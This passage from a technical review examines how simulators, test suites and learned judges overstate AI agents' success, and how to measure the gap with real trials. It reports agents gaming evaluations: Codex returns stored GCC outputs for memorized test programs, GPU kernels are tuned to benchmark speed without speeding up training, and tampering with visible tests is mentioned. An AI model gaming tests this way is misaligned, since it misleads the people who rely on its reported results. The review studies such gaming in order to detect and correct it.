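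A simulator that overrates plans can still be useful for training. A model trained on 1,000 successful games from the engine succeeded in 47.5% of 200 test games, compared with 43.0% for a model trained on 1,000 games that had succeeded in the simulator. Training on both sets gave 53.5%, almost the same as the 54.0% from training on 2,000 engine games. All the tests ran in the engine, so the simulator's overestimates could not inflate these results.

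### When looking ahead helps

The most favourable result for language-model simulators comes from WebShop. In Huang and colleagues' lookahead experiment, the agent proposed five actions at each step, a simulator predicted the page each would lead to, and the agent chose the most promising one. Qwen3-8B's success rate in the actual shop rose from 14.5% to 25.5% (from 29 to 51 of 200 tasks), and GPT-4o's rose from 19.0% to 26.5%.

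These figures measure achieved success, and the improvement for Qwen3-8B is too large to be plausible as chance. The type of simulator made little difference. A simulator trained to preserve the agent's behaviour gave the best results, but one with ordinary supervised training solved only three fewer tasks with Qwen3-8B (24.0% success) and one fewer with GPT-4o (26.0%).

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the simulated pages. The baseline agent did not consider five alternatives at every step, and considering alternatives may help by itself. Testing an agent that proposes five actions and chooses among them without a simulator would separate the two effects. The reported results also cover only one number of candidates, so they do not show whether a larger search would continue to help.

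Li and colleagues varied how many simulated checks an agent could make while shopping in WebShop, with limits of 2, 4, 10 and 50. Before buying a product, the agent simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. Otherwise it continued shopping. All seven agents did better with checks than without. Their average success rate rose from 30.2% without checks to 34.7% with up to two, but fell to 33.7% with up to fifty.

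GPT-4o's success rate kept rising with more checks, from 29% with none to 37% with fifty. GPT-4-turbo's rose from 18% to 33% with two checks, then fell to 26% with fifty. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks fill the agent's context with simulated material and change how it behaves. More checks also give a wrong purchase more chances to pass. The success rates alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but they show that most of the benefit came from the first few checks.

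### When foresight fails

In other experiments, access to a simulator made most agents worse. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested nine models that process both images and text on tasks that included navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. Before acting, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment. With this access, average success fell by 4 to 8 points for six models, rose by 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and stayed the same for the ninth.

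Exploitation can't explain these losses, because the copy made no prediction errors. Some agents rarely used the copy, such as GPT-4o, which used it in 18% of tasks. But Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task and had the largest loss, and performance fell further when the researchers required agents to simulate first. Agents often got stuck in loops of simulating and replanning, or misread what they had seen. Qian and colleagues also found that agents tended to simulate to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. The WebShop procedure forced the agent to compare five actions, which may be one reason it worked better, although the tasks and models also differed.

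Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, report similar problems with simulators that do make errors. They tested two existing methods with two language models and two styles of agent in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the agent did worse with the simulator's predictions than without a simulator. The largest drop was from 50% to 31%.

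Zhang and colleagues' system, WorldEvolver, stores the outcomes of earlier actions and derives written rules from its mistakes. It shows a prediction to the agent only if the language model assigned a high enough probability to the words in it. With Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model, the agent scored 1.5 to 7.8 points higher with WorldEvolver than without a simulator in all four settings. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, it scored higher in two settings and lower in two, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already infer most consequences of its actions.

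These success rates count a task as solved if any of five trials succeeds, so the rate for a single trial is likely to be lower. In one ScienceWorld test with WorldEvolver, the rate was 46% over five trials but 23% for one.

### Why one-step accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually test a simulator by comparing its next prediction with what happened, since this requires only recorded data. The results can be misleading. The Qwen2.5 simulator of Li and colleagues predicted the next state exactly more often in WebShop (79% of cases) than in TextWorld (71%), yet its consistency ratio was lower in WebShop (0.67) than in TextWorld (0.92). This is partly because an exact-match test counts harmless differences in wording as errors, and TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways.

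A prediction can also be nearly right but omit something the agent needs to succeed. Huang and colleagues took WebShop pages and removed either the product the agent needed or some irrelevant ones. The pages without the needed product scored 0.97 on BERTScore, a common measure of textual similarity, while the others scored 0.86. A GPT-4o judge also preferred the pages without the needed product, even though the agent could no longer succeed on them.

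An alternative measure uses a second language model, which stays fixed during training, to calculate how likely the recorded next action is given the real page and given the predicted page. A prediction scores higher when the two probabilities are closer. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, predicted pages without the needed product scored 0.10 and the others scored 0.76.

Training a Llama-based WebShop simulator with this measure lowered its exact-match accuracy from 77.4% to 76.0%. But the task-by-task ratio rose for three of the four agents tested, including from 0.71 to 0.89 for GPT-4o, and stayed the same for the fourth.

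A large change in one-step accuracy may also barely affect planning. When Zhang and colleagues cleared WorldEvolver's memory before each run, its exact-match accuracy fell from 53% to 44% in ALFWorld and from 52% to 21% in ScienceWorld. Clearing the memory before each planning task lowered success by only about one point. The planning test let the memory build up over the five trials of a task, which reduced the effect. Many wrong predictions also do no harm, because they do not change what the agent does or because the agent can adjust after seeing the real result.

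More accurate predictions don't always help agents, either. With Gemma 4 26B, one of the two existing methods predicted 20% of ALFWorld observations exactly, while the same model without retrieved examples predicted 4%. Agents that used the method's predictions still did worse than agents without a simulator, in both environments and with both styles of agent.

### Video simulators and failed grasps

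Robotics researchers train models to generate a video of what would happen next, given a camera image and a sequence of robot movements. A common problem is that most of the recorded demonstrations these models learn from are successful. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that show an object rising with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. A planner that relies on such a video would rate a missed grasp as a success.

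Researchers tested how often simulators generate physically implausible events by changing the end position of recorded arm movements and generating videos of the results. Three people checked 160 videos from each model. After ordinary training, DreamTrue produced an implausible interaction between robot and object in 48% of its videos. For four other simulators, the share ranged from 7.5% to 54%.

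The defects would have been hard to predict from a standard test on recorded movements. At that stage, DreamTrue's videos already matched the recordings more closely than those of all four competitors on three measures of image similarity. GE-Sim 2.0, the competitor with the fewest interaction defects, scored clearly worse than DreamTrue on all three.

To fix the problem, the team trained a defect detector on human annotations of about 45,000 videos, then used its scores to improve the simulator. The share of videos in which human annotators found interaction defects fell from 48% to 6%. The human check matters because this training could have led the simulator to produce defects that the detector misses. However, a plausible video can still be wrong. If the simulator shows the gripper missing an object that the real robot would have picked up, annotators would see no defect. The 6% counts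 only visible defects, and measuring the success gap would require carrying out the changed movements on a robot.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. They turn successful demonstrations into likely failures by shifting the arm or changing when the gripper opens and closes. Two learned scores then reward videos that follow the changed movements and look physically plausible. One intended use of the simulator is policy evaluation, or estimating how well different robot control programs (policies) would perform.

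### Ranking policies is easier than searching for one

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still overrate them. Suppose it turns half of all failed grasps into successes. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would then score 95%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time would score 75%. The ranking would be correct, and predicted and actual success would correlate perfectly across any number of policies. But the simulator would overrate the weaker policy by 25 points and the stronger one by only 5.

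In TextWorld, Huang and colleagues' ordinary supervised simulator ranked agents in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Yet it credited Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with solving 85 of 200 tasks when the model had solved none in the actual game. GPT-5 solved all 200 in both. Training the simulator to preserve behaviour reduced the 85 false successes to 19 but raised the rank correlation only to 0.90, so the correlation barely reflected a large change in the success gap.

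Ranking also becomes harder when the policies come from a search. If six policies have actual success rates of 20%, 30% and so on up to 70%, and a simulator's estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected correlation between estimated and actual success is about 0.98, because the policies differ by far more than the error. If a developer then produces 100 variants of the best policy, and their actual success rates have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the correlation among the variants falls to about 0.3. The variant with the highest score would appear to beat the average variant by 7.9 points but would actually beat it by 0.8.

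This calculation assumes that the simulator's errors are no larger for the new variants than for the original six policies. That assumption may also fail if the developer trains the variants inside the simulator, because training can produce behaviour that works only there, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment.

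## How far do test suites and learned judges overstate what agents achieve?

Agents that need no simulator still depend on the tests or judges that score their work. In a 2026 benchmark, coding agents passed almost all the tests they could see but often far fewer of the hidden ones. Most of these failures came from programs whose parts did not work together, and only a few came from cheating. Learned judges accept many wrong answers, and a search that relies on them at every step of a solution can get worse as it uses more compute. Learned judges help most where checking an answer takes much less effort than finding it.

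### Thirty programs with visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to 110,000 for an operating system kernel. For each program, the agent received a written specification, starter code and visible tests, which it could run after every revision.

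Each visible test checks a single feature, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables and whether it can group the results, and a hidden test may require both in one query. The average task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests, and the reference solution passes them all.

Zhao and colleagues subtract the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible tests. The result resembles the success gap, but it counts tests passed instead of tasks solved. The two sets of tests also differ in difficulty, so part of the gap may exist before any search.

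Longer programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst-case gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some of the rest is probably noise, since a few tasks have very few hidden tests. The SQL database task has only 11, so each test changes the pass rate by about 9 points.

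All the models had visible pass rates close to 100%, so those rates hardly distinguished them. On hidden tests, models with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did clearly worse, and even the strongest models had lower pass rates than on the visible tests.

### Three ways to search for a program

An outer program repeatedly prompted each agent to improve its code, using one of three search strategies. Linear search revises a single program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises a single program but returns the version with the highest pass rate on the visible tests. AIDE grows a tree of versions and keeps extending the one that scores highest on those tests.

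None of the three had the smallest gap for every agent. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, had its highest hidden pass rate with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran several other models, had its largest gap with AIDE.

Linear search does not use the visible tests to choose a final version. Claude Code's gap was about as large with linear search as with the other two strategies, so most of it probably arose while the agent was writing and revising the code.

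More search steps did not close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew in the later steps. It also grew under AIDE and linear search, but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The largest gaps persisted throughout and often widened. A widening gap doesn't necessarily mean that programs got worse, because both pass rates can rise at the same time. A program can also have no gap because it does not work at all, as happened with some of the C compilers that the agents wrote.

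An earlier study by the same team, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, found that search had a larger effect. Agents rewrote 43 GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. The visible score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a better hidden score by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100 steps.

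The study counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran faster by itself but did not speed up training. This happened in 73.8% of cases. Some of these kernels may be real improvements. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1% of that time, and random variation between runs can hide a saving that small.

The team also had agents review their own search history for signs of reward hacking. On the kernel tasks, two review schedules lowered the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to about 60%, but two others did not lower it. On a set of algorithm-design tasks, the schedule that had worked best for kernels raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

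### Does a gap mean that the agent gamed the tests?

Zhao and colleagues argue that any positive gap reflects gaming. The hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests, so a correct program would have no gap. This shows that a program with a gap is faulty, but not that the agent gamed the tests. The agent may have been unable to write a better program, which would also explain why weaker models have larger gaps.

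Suppose an agent makes an honest attempt, and each feature of its program works in 90% of cases, independently of the others. The program passes 90% of the tests that check one feature, 73% of those that combine three, and 59% of those that combine five. Pass rates on the combined tests are therefore 17 or 31 points lower than on the single-feature tests, even if the agent never saw any of the tests. Larger programs have more features that can interact, so these interactions could also explain part of the gap's growth with length.

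Four programs that Zhao and colleagues examined show how different the causes can be:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that memorized the visible tests | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with features that do not work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler developed without SpecBench's tests | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

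The first is clearly cheating. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognizes each test program and returns the stored output. The search also exploited the tests. Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler earlier in the same search, but AIDE chose the table because it passed more visible tests.

For the SQL database, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and these parts did not share information about tables and columns. A query that joined employees with departments and grouped the result by a joined column therefore failed. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate. When they sorted the agents' programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and features that did not work together and unhandled special cases were much more common.

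Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the last compiler in the table, 186,000 lines long, under human supervision. Nobody had optimized it for SpecBench, so its gap cannot come from gaming the visible tests. The compiler failed about 50 of the 299 hidden tests, nearly all of which contained invalid programs that a compiler should reject. During development, its main check had been a GCC test suite of valid programs. Half of SpecBench's hidden tests for this task come from that suite, so the hidden pass rate of 83.3% probably overstates how well the compiler works.

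Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues separates ability from incentive more directly. They expanded the visible tests to include combinations of features and left the hidden tests unchanged. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could make the features work together once the visible tests required it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the combinations in these tasks were too difficult for the agents. If so, part of the gap they call reward hacking is due to a lack of skill.

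### Counting cheats directly

Researchers can count the runs in which an agent cheated instead of measuring a gap. Zhao and colleagues cite several such studies. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark (Thaman, 2026), reinforcement learning after the initial training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

Such counts can't be compared directly with a gap in pass rates. If one program in 30 were a lookup table like Codex's, it would add only about 3 points to the average gap, and even a rate of 13.9% would add about 13 points. Rates in this range could not account for Claude Code's gaps of 43 to 48 points.

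Counts also depend on how well the detector works. Zhao and colleagues cite a test by Deshpande and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks. If a detector misses that many and never flags an honest run, a reported rate of 5% means that about 8% of runs involved cheating. Still, hidden tests may be a worse detector. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor and colleagues, 2025), which Zhao and colleagues also cite, language-model judges were better than hidden tests at finding reward hacking. For example, if an agent tampers with the visible test for a feature that already works, hidden tests don't reveal it because the feature passes them too.

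But a low cheating rate doesn't mean the program works well enough to use. The SQL database failed about two thirds of its hidden tests even though there was no cheating.

### Research agents that rewrite themselves

The same team and one more researcher then built a system that improves research agents by rewriting their code, described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A research agent is a program that uses a language model to improve other code, such as a script that trains a model. An outer agent proposes a change to the research agent, and the new version works on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget. The research agent receives only a public score for its solutions, while the outer agent keeps the change only if the average score on hidden data improves. In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 changes and accepted seven.

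The researchers then tested the agents on GPU kernels, a kind of task not used in the selection. The reward-hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the version accepted at step 47 and 32% for the one accepted at step 85. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

These percentages are 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases out of 38. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the fall from 55% to 32% would run from about 2 to 45 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each case pairs a kernel with a type of model to train, and several cases can share a kernel. The final agent and the human-built one differ by only three cases, which could easily be chance.

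The cause of the fall is also unclear. Hidden scores determined which changes survived, so a change that improved only the public scores would have had no advantage. The final agent's prompts also state that solutions will be scored on data the language model cannot see, and the agent no longer always extends its highest-scoring solution. Either change might have lowered the rate. A third change, which penalizes unusually high scores, is an unlikely cause because it did not alter which solution was chosen when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the runs. The rate again includes kernels that run faster alone but do not speed up training, so it could also have fallen because the agent learned to write more useful kernels.

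The final agent also contains a patch for a faulty scoring script, which had crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the repair could have raised the agent's grade, so the selection would have favoured it anyway.

### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

Test suites become less reliable as the models that write the programs improve. Iyengar measured this on HumanEval programs written by 17 models, treating the benchmark's original tests as the verifier and the larger HumanEval+ test suite as the ground truth. The false positive rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early small model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the models' accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in these data. A likely reason is that a strong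 model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs, which a small test suite does not cover.

Accepted programs can be more reliable even when the false positive rate is higher. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 15% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. If each model writes 1,000 programs, the tests might accept 13 of the weak model's 850 wrong programs and 31 of the strong model's 100. Wrong programs would then make up 8% of the weak model's accepted programs but only 3% of the strong model's. Iyengar's result is therefore compatible with the smaller gaps of stronger models on SpecBench.

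Learned reward models had a similar problem, but it was easier to correct. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger version's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar adjusted the passing score for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to nine. A pass/fail test suite has no passing score to adjust, so the only remedy is to write more tests.

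### Judges that share mistakes or reject good work

Language-model judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar analysed eight judges' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. The judges accepted 51% of wrong answers on average, so if they erred independently at that rate, only about 15% would be accepted by six or more.

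A majority vote over nine randomly chosen judge calls therefore barely helped. It accepted 95.5% of the correct answers, compared with 93.1% for a single call, but also 53.4% of the wrong ones, compared with 50.7%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call and slightly more correct ones. This raised achieved success by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

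The best selection method also differed between MATH-500 and GPQA. Choosing the answer scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, was correct on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it was correct on only about 43%, less than a single judge call.

A verifier can also lower an agent's success rate by rejecting correct work. Iyengar analysed an agent that had one attempt at each problem in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a language model as the verifier. The agent solved 32.5% of the problems when it submitted every patch, but only 25.1% when it submitted just the patches that the verifier rated at least 50% likely to be correct. The verifier had rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. This loss is not exploitation, because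 it comes from rejecting good patches rather than accepting bad ones. It might be worth accepting if a wrong patch does more harm than no patch.

Wrongly rejecting a patch matters less when the agent has more attempts. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates the verifier's error rates from a small labelled sample, selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more. Submitting the patch with the highest score worked better still, with a solve rate 4.4 points higher than the best filter's at 16 attempts.

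### Verifiers that prune unfinished solutions

The verifiers discussed so far score finished work. Verifier-guided beam search also uses a verifier to choose which partial solutions to continue. In each round, a language model writes several possible next steps for each partial solution, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring few. This can save a lot of work, but if low scores eliminate every partial solution that could have led to the right answer, later rounds cannot recover them.

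*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes several complete solutions. It tests two 7-billion-parameter models and measures coverage, which counts a problem as solved if at least one finished solution is correct. The table compares the two methods at the same number of finished solutions.

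| Problems and verifier | Point at which sampling overtook search | Search's deficit at 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, verifier that scores the correctness of each step | by 16 solutions | about 5 points |
| MATH, verifier that predicts final success | 4 solutions | about 20 points |

With one finished solution each, beam search was ahead of repeated sampling, by more than 20 points in the GSM8K case. The comparison favours beam search because it also generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept. As beam search kept more solutions, its coverage usually continued to rise, but more slowly than repeated sampling's. Generating more candidates without keeping more did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it.

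Yu and colleagues traced most failures to the verifier. In 77% to 89% of the unsolved problems, the search had at some point generated a usable partial solution but kept none. They counted a partial solution as usable if the model could complete it correctly at least once in 4 or 16 tries. This is a generous test, because the model can reach the right answer from a poor partial solution by luck. Selecting partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, raised the chance of keeping a usable one by up to 12 points. The deficit was also larger on unfamiliar problems. On the hardest level of MATH, beam search with 32 solutions was 24 points behind when the verifier had trained on problems of that level and 33 points behind when it had not.

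More search can also lower accuracy with newer verifiers. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) tested beam search with a verifier whose training data came from MATH. They raised the search budget from one to eight, using the same number for the solutions kept and the candidates for each one. Beam search remained competitive on MATH. When it scored solutions by the correctness of their steps, its accuracy began to fall at a budget of about five on OlympiadBench, a set of harder mathematics problems, and about three on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Each of these accuracy curves comes from only 100 questions.

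A larger test, with five solutions and five candidates for each, shows where some of the accuracy was lost:

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% |
| Beam search, verifier picks the answer | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% |
| Beam search, surviving solutions vote | 78.4% | 41.1% | 62.1% |
| Random acceptance of steps, then a vote | 81.1% | 45.0% | 70.3% |

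On ScienceQA, beam search was 11 points worse than a single attempt when the verifier picked the final answer, but 6 points better when a vote among the five surviving solutions decided it. The search had therefore often found the right answer, but the verifier had picked a wrong one. The last method, proposed by Fadeeva and colleagues, accepts each step with a probability that depends on the step's score. It also uses a second verifier to predict whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, because a step that merely restates the problem is correct but makes no progress.

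Wider beam search can help if the scores are good enough. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) varied only the scorer, keeping the models and the search the same. At each step, the search kept the four highest-scoring of 16 candidates. With a trained step verifier, accuracy on 5,975 questions from ten subjects rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single attempt, depending on the model. When the models instead scored steps by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model, one model's accuracy hardly changed and the other two lost 3.9 and 5.4 points.

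Dalal and colleagues explain this with a model in which one of $n$ candidates is correct. Its true quality exceeds that of the others by $\Delta$, and all scores have independent random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score among the wrong candidates grows with $n$ and passes the average score of the correct one at roughly

$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

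They expect larger searches to do worse than a single attempt, but this does not follow from their assumptions. As in the earlier model with noisy scores, a higher score still means a better candidate on average, so selection does no harm. For a search to do worse, the scorer has to favour wrong steps systematically. Perplexity might do so, because a predictable step can easily be wrong. Chance may also have contributed, since the loss of 5.4 points, for a Llama model, is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference.

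### When checking is easier than solving

Web research suits verifiers well because finding an answer can take dozens of searches, while checking it takes only a few. In one BrowseComp benchmark question, the agent has to name a 1992 video game from clues about its series, such as the fifth game being the first with Chinese dubbing. These clues are easy to look up once someone suggests a game.

In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025), the open-weight model GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. The verifier was the same agent, prompted instead to search for evidence and rate its confidence in the answer.

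Taking the most common of eight answers gave 35.7% accuracy. Weighting each answer's vote by the verifier's confidence raised accuracy to 45% with about 100 extra tool calls. Using 32 answers instead of eight, without a verifier, took about 560 extra calls and reached only 40.8%. With another model, Kimi K2, the verifier raised accuracy from about 10% to 18% with 77 extra calls, while using more answers without the verifier reached 15.2% with 370.

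These figures come from 100 questions, so the verifier's improvement for GLM-4.5 is about nine more correct answers. But both models improved, and the figures measure achieved success, so an overconfident verifier could not have inflated them. One plausible reason is that the verifier looks up new evidence, whereas a judge that only reads a mathematical solution can accept the faulty argument in it.

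More effort within a single attempt helped less reliably. When Zeng and colleagues told GLM-4.5 to keep searching after it had given an answer, accuracy rose from 19% to 27%, but repeating the instruction too many times lowered performance. They also left out the verifier on xbench-DeepSearch, a benchmark where checking an answer was about as hard as finding it.

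## How should the real check be chosen, and how many trials does it need?

An evaluator should measure achieved success on the plans the search selected, using a check that makes different mistakes from the verifier and plays no part in the search. A hundred such trials give the success rate to within about 10 percentage points, and halving that margin takes about four times as many. Simulated outcomes can replace some of the real trials, but only if the simulator accurately predicts which plans will succeed.

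### Five requirements and what goes wrong without them

Each requirement prevents a particular kind of error in $G_N$:

1. The check must not share the verifier's errors. If it looks up hotels in the same old records as the Lisbon simulator, it also passes the closed guesthouse, and the measured gap is zero.
2. Its results must never influence selection. Otherwise the search favours plans that pass the check by luck, and $G_N$ rises even if no more trips succeed.
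3. It must demand only what the task demands. A check that also requires breakfast would fail good plans, and the evaluator might mistake these failures for exploitation. SpecBench's hidden tests meet this requirement.
4. It must cover the plans that the search selected. Among plans drawn at random, the closed guesthouse may be too rare to notice, even if the search picks it whenever it comes up.
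5. The evaluator must repeat it when the agent changes. A new agent makes different mistakes, and test suites tend to accept more of the wrong programs that stronger models write.

Errors that the check only partly shares with the simulator are harder to notice than errors it shares fully. In the earlier example with eight plans per traveller, the simulator predicted 90 successes and 55 occurred, so it was wrong about 35 trips. If a second language model used as the check accepts half of those 35, the count will be 72 or 73 successes, and the gap will appear to be about 17 points instead of 35. The second model may look reliable on ordinary plans, so the evaluator has to test it on plans that the simulator wrongly accepted.

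Like the judges on MATH-500, three language-model judges that graded web agents shared errors, according to an analysis cited in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026).

### Reusing a small evaluation set

Hu and Tang tested the effect of breaking the second requirement. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The tasks were classifying questions by type (TREC), identifying what a bank customer wants (Banking77) and solving mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang measured the real accuracy on another 600 items per task, which the loop never used.

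With 16 items in the evaluation set, the final score exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, it exceeded it by 1 to 5 points. These figures come from a study with eight runs per condition, for which Hu and Tang had written down five hypotheses in advance. Only the one about overstated scores held up fairly well:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger evaluation set leads to larger real gains | Held on TREC for both models tested (by 10.5 and 6.4 points), but not on GSM8K |
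| A larger set reduces the overstatement | Held in three of four settings, by about 15 points; the fourth, Banking77, fell short of significance (10.5 points, p = 0.058) |
| With 16 items, the loop makes the model worse on Banking77 | Failed: accuracy changed by −0.6 ± 0.7 points |
| A stricter acceptance threshold, calibrated on pilot runs, beats keeping any apparent improvement | Failed: final accuracy was 2.1 points lower on average |
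| Choosing on half of the items and confirming on the other half beats keeping any apparent improvement | Failed: final accuracy was 1.6 points lower on average |

Reuse distorted the reported scores much more consistently than it harmed the instructions. On Banking77 with 16 items, the reported score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy stayed about the same, but on TREC the loop produced large real gains even with 16 items. An inflated score therefore doesn't show that a system got worse, and a separate check is still needed even with a more cautious acceptance rule.

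The same problem appeared in GEPA, a widely used program for optimizing prompts. With 16 validation items, its own scores implied an improvement of 18.8 points on Banking77, when the real improvement was 1.2. On TREC they implied 38.8 points when the real gain was 19.2. With 256 items, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. (GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so this does not affect their published results.)

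Hu and Tang scored the original and current instructions on 64 items the loop had not used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used for selection with 16 items. In loops of that size, the reported gain had been 10.8 points too high on average, and the new items removed this bias. But a single estimate was typically off by 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 for the loop's own report. The real gain averaged 6.2 points, so a typical gain would be hard to distinguish from none with one such check. With 128 items the error was 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred items.

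The new items lose this advantage once someone uses them for selection, for example by checking ten finished systems on the same 64 items and publishing the best result.

### How many real trials

If the agent succeeds at a rate $G$ in $n$ independent trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate is approximately

$$G \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{G(1-G)}{n}}.$$

At a success rate of 50%, 100 trials give an uncertainty of ±10 points and 385 give ±5. Rates near 0% or 100% need fewer trials for the same precision; at 90%, 100 trials give ±6. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that robotics papers often include only 20 to 40 trials. At a success rate of 50%, that leaves an uncertainty of ±15 to 22 points, so a 10-point gap between predicted and achieved success could easily go unnoticed.

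Measuring how $G_N$ changes with the search budget is harder, because both ends of the comparison are uncertain. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks at N = 1 and 56 of 100 different tasks at N = 16. The difference is 6 points, with an interval of ±14. Running both budgets on the same tasks narrows it, because a task that is easy or hard at both budgets no longer adds noise. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that the agent solves only at the large budget and $c$ the share that it solves only at the small one. The difference and its interval are then

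$$(b-c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the larger search gains 12 of the 100 shared tasks and loses 6, the interval around its 6-point gain is ±8 points. An equally narrow interval would take about 280 tasks per budget if each budget had its own set. For the interval to just exclude zero, the comparison needs about 190 shared tasks, or 530 per budget with separate sets.

Reusing saved candidates also helps. When a search over 16 plans includes the eight from a smaller search, the two searches choose the same plan in half of the tasks. To estimate the search-induced gap, the evaluator can subtract each task's outcome from its prediction at both budgets and calculate how much the difference grew. The average increase across tasks is the estimate, and the spread of the increases gives its uncertainty.

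These formulas assume the tasks are independent, which is often wrong. Ten programming tasks from the same software repository may all depend on whether the agent understands that repository. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 repositories. In 19% of the simulations, an analysis that treated all tasks as independent found a difference that did not exist. The rate fell to 3.5% when the analysis treated each repository as one unit.

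Evaluators also go wrong by checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look decisive. In 200 simulated evaluations, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every one of 3,000 trials. The interval contained the true value at every point in only 53.5% of the evaluations. Confidence sequences, which are intervals designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%, but they are wider. An evaluator who doesn't use them should fix the number of trials in advance.

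### Correcting many simulated outcomes with a few real ones

Since simulations are cheap, an evaluator may want to use them to estimate achieved success. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to do this without trusting the simulator. The evaluator simulates many plans, executes a random sample of them, and subtracts the average error found in the sample from the simulated success rate. For $M$ simulated plans and $n$ executed ones,

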